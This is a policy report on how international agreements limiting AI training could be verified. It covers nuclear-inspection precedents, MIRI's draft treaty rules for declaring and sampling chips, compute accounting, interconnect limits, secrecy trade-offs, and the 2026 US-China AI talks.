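Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's own staff request visits, often to settle minor questions, so a visit generally doesn't imply that another government has accused anyone. This matters even more for chips, because so many ordinary buildings could contain them and most suspicions would be wrong.

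### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, argues that with enough preparation, the main problems of checking large training runs would be no harder than ones states have already solved for nuclear weapons. Engineers would first need a secure and affordable way to check what chips are doing without exposing the models on them. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system they could expand later.

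Arms control offers precedents for most of this. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, which is surely more sensitive than the address of a data center. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, or 2% of the cost of the Colossus cluster's hardware. The strongest inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones. At first, the IAEA inspected only research reactors and similar facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

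Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest nuclear verification systems, but this offers only limited reassurance, because very few states are known to have tried to cheat while under them and successful cheating would not appear in the record. Inspectors can also be slow to reach a conclusion, even under these systems. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activity.

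*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for agreements about how AI systems behave, but much less so for agreements about how many chips a country has, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A limit on training falls in between, since inspectors could count the chips but would also have to find out what the chips had been used for.

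States may also be less willing to accept inspections for AI. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, but a country that limits its AI chips may lose some of the chips' commercial benefits. Baker wrote in 2023 that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority, and expected them to make greater sacrifices if the risks became more pressing.

Governments changed their minds about nuclear controls only after frightening events. Serious negotiations on the spread of nuclear weapons followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, when the IAEA was 40 years old. If chip inspections developed at the same pace, every chip now in use would wear out before inspectors gained the right to look for undeclared ones.

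## Inspecting declared data centers and chip stocks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, which includes rules for inspecting AI chips and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want a halt that might last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. Governments that wanted a much looser limit could still use most of the inspection procedure.

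### Deciding what to declare

Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. AI chips are not sharply distinct from other advanced processors, so the draft relies mainly on how much computing power is in one place. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100e, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as a group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are in servers connected by fast enough links. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit.

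The memory rule would matter for Chinese chips such as the Ascend 910C. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eleven would exceed the limit even though they equal only about 8 H100e. The draft also lists every supercomputer as an example of a group that states must declare, so it would cover LineShine even though that machine has no separate AI accelerators.

Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network links. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, but the smallest clusters might have to move into larger data centers, and their owners would use them remotely.

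Moving chips into fewer buildings would greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so covering the 1,129 facilities that China's National Data Administration monitors would take more than 5,600. The draft would let the technical body demand further consolidation if there were too many sites to monitor. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

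### Counting chips at one site

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centers and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is there. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, but its owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. By the sampling formula used earlier for hidden clusters, inspectors who look for about 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

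To find missing chips, inspectors have to draw the sample from the declared list of serial numbers, because a sample taken from the racks can't include a chip that isn't there. Sampling from the racks can reveal undeclared chips, whose serial numbers aren't on the list. A thorough inspection would include both checks.

The 300 chips should also be in about 300 different servers, because an owner would probably remove whole servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would be quicker and would cover 304 chips, but if 1% of the servers were gone, a sample of 38 would have only a 32% chance of including one of them.

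If each check took ten minutes, five inspectors could finish in about ten hours. During that time, the owner would have to stop all deliveries and keep the inspectors' list secret from anyone who could bring in a missing chip. Inspectors would also need to test each chip's built-in key, in case the owner had installed dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case.

Sampling is more efficient when inspectors treat the whole country as one list. In the last section, the suggested quantity that matters for a ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations was 4,000 H100e. If mainland China's 2.8 million H100e were all H100s on one register and 4,000 were missing, about 2,100 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The sampled chips could be in a thousand buildings, so travel would take much more time than counting.

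None of this would reveal an undeclared site. Even a full count of the chips at the declared site would test only whether what was declared is correct, not whether anything was left out. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a second data center exists, and they then find all 100,000 declared chips at the first one. They would have found the same number whether or not the second site existed, so they should still think the chance is 20%.

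### Filming the halls and following the chips

A count is accurate only for the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and exit controls to stop an owner from moving chips between visits. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about nine a week, and inspectors could compare each replacement with the video.

Under the draft, a state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Another proposal is for governments to buy broken chips, so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret. These rules would avoid the problem Iraq created when it destroyed weapons without witnesses.

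### The missing baseline

With reliable national totals, inspectors could estimate how many chips a state had left out:

undeclared chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites

A country's total chip stock is hard to establish because manufacturers sold millions of AI chips before any registry existed, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking them. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimates implied that mainland China had about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e. If China had declared 1.7 million at the time and inspectors had found every declared chip, the undeclared remainder could still have been anywhere from zero to 1 million H100e. The top of that range is 250 times the 4,000 H100e that inspectors would be trying to detect.

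The draft proposes narrowing the range with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. It argues that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through channels that left a trace. Smuggling weakens this argument. In the Supermicro case, the paperwork allegedly led to a false buyer in Southeast Asia. For Chinese chips, the most important records belong to Huawei and SMIC, and a government that was hiding chips could also falsify them.

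Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips or move them to a monitored building, perhaps with cheap electricity as an incentive. This might bring in many smuggled chips that belong to private companies, since selling them is legal in China. It would do nothing about chips the Chinese government itself wanted to hide.

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. The draft would put monitors at every stage, from making the memory to assembling the servers. Monitoring would have to start immediately because, at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s during the 120 days that states have to prepare their registers. The draft would therefore stop production at any factory without monitoring. China might find that harder to accept than the inspections.

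One option in the draft is a slower start, in which states declare sites above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give intelligence agencies time to prepare for the smaller sites, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

### Visiting suspect sites

A state that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. Once the agreement's executive council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search departing vehicles, which would make it much harder to truck the servers away. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year in any one country.

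The weak point is that the council would approve inspections by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas no country can block an inspection alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A veto would make the other side more suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because any government might refuse to let inspectors into a secret military base.

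### Checking what the chips are doing

An owner could declare every chip honestly and still use them for a banned training run. Mauricio Baker of RAND, who wrote the nuclear verification study discussed above, also wrote a 2025 working paper with four colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It describes six ways to detect such a run, which it calls layers because each could provide evidence without the others.

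| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | A state might tamper with the chips, and older ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much work the chips did | Inspectors also need secure computers to rerun declared jobs |
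| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and his colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. That seems optimistic for taps and sensors, because they can only monitor buildings that inspectors know about. For an undeclared site, inspectors would depend mainly on people and intelligence.

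The technical layers would help inspectors do what researchers call compute accounting. The operator lists every job its chips ran, and inspectors check whether enough unexplained time is left for a banned run. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose inspectors can confirm jobs that took 70 million of them. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the other 2 million hours would be enough for:

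2,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Inspectors have explained 97% of the time at this site, but the remaining 3% is enough for more than five times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. To rule out a run of that size, they would have to explain more than 99.5% of each month, and even then a run could continue from one month to the next. If the limit were 10²⁶, the same unexplained hours would be enough for only about 6% of a banned run.

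Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the speed of links between groups of chips, which doesn't require a record of every job. Training needs much faster links between chips than answering text questions does, so inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could keep serving users but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think operators could create these groups with small changes to existing equipment.

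This method also works much better with a high limit. At the same 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would need about 31 years to complete 10²⁶ operations, but less than four months for 10²⁴. Under the draft treaty's limit, inspectors would have to use much smaller groups or check what each group was running.

### What is possible now

Researchers at MIRI and RAND agree that inspectors could start work before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could begin physical inspections immediately and set up a chip registry in less than a year. Baker and his colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the most readily available of their six layers. They expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers solve many problems, such as detecting data that an operator has designed to fool a test.

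The draft treaty is more specific. Citing earlier research, it estimates that the best security mechanisms for new chips were two to five years away in late 2025. It also estimates that engineers could add devices to existing chips in one to two years, but only if inspectors already knew where the chips were. The two MIRI works have the same lead author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

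The sources differ more on what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology, and the draft goes further by requiring owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't adequately monitor. Baker and his colleagues look for methods that would keep models, data and code confidential, which means waiting for much of the equipment to be ready. They also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, while the draft starts at just over 16 chips. A limit that only large projects could break would therefore be much closer to practical than the one MIRI wants.

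### What inspectors might learn

The main objection to inspections is that they could reveal military and commercial secrets. Foreign inspectors in a data center might learn who its customers are, how its network works or even how to steal a model. Military data centers may also contain secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

A list of sites is sensitive too, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. The draft treats this as an advantage. It proposes concentrating chips in places that other countries could disable if a state broke the agreement, and it explicitly allows military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. A government would have good reason to worry about this, especially since Israel bombed Iran the day after Iran declared a new enrichment plant.

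One proposed answer is managed access, which lets inspectors see only what they need. An operator could cover screens and labels, and take inspectors only to the servers in their sample. Arms inspectors have used this approach for decades, for example when they inspected covered warheads under New START. The difficulty with chips is that the sample has to be random. If an operator could close 5% of a 100,000-chip site to inspectors, it could list all 1,000 missing chips as being in the closed part, where inspectors would never look for them.

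The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and more automatic monitoring. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but a military data center would become the obvious place for a banned training run. The draft also requires inspectors to protect secrets, yet the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it collects, unredacted, so a Chinese company would get little protection from the government it probably worries about most.

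Another answer is equipment that both sides trust. A network tap could examine a company's data inside a sealed box and report only whether the job matched the declaration. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a back door in the box. Both would also need a small, secure cluster to rerun some jobs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." Some of the necessary chip features are already in commercial use for ordinary security, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. Baker and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

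Inspectors could also limit themselves to checks that reveal little, such as recording serial numbers, power use and the speed of network links. Counting serial numbers is simple and gives away almost nothing about a model. Power readings are harder to interpret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could recognize training from them alone if a state was trying to disguise it. They think the method might work if inspectors could temporarily see the code, but owners want to keep it secret. Checking that links between groups of chips are slow avoids this problem, since inspectors only have to examine the cables and switches.

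Secrecy is therefore a much stronger objection to checking how chips are used than to counting them. Two governments could count each other's chips with existing methods if they were willing to reveal where the chips are.

### What governments have accepted

The United States and China have been talking about AI safety since they agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, rather than monitoring chips.

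On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. But the two sides kept chip export controls out of these talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

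When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House did not define "incident", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. About a week after the visit, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

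The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety but may be referring to the same promise. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

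None of these announcements commits either country to declare its chips or data centers or to admit inspectors. The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check from outside, because counting chips doesn't show who makes those decisions.

The steps so far resemble the early stages in the draft, which suggests starting with a joint statement by the two leaders and limited declarations about chips, followed by secure communication channels and a confidential annual exchange of data center locations and capacities. Washington and Beijing have started on the statements and channels but have skipped the declarations.

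The American government also opposes the kind of institution the draft would create. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. This position would rule out an international technical body more clearly than it would a private exchange between two governments, like the one under New START.

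Such an exchange could begin with sites above 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia is already that large and that Huawei's Horinger campus should be by late December. Satellite images already show both, and xAI has publicized Colossus 2, so declaring these sites would give away few secrets. Each government could compare the other's figures with its own estimates before deciding whether to ask for a visit.
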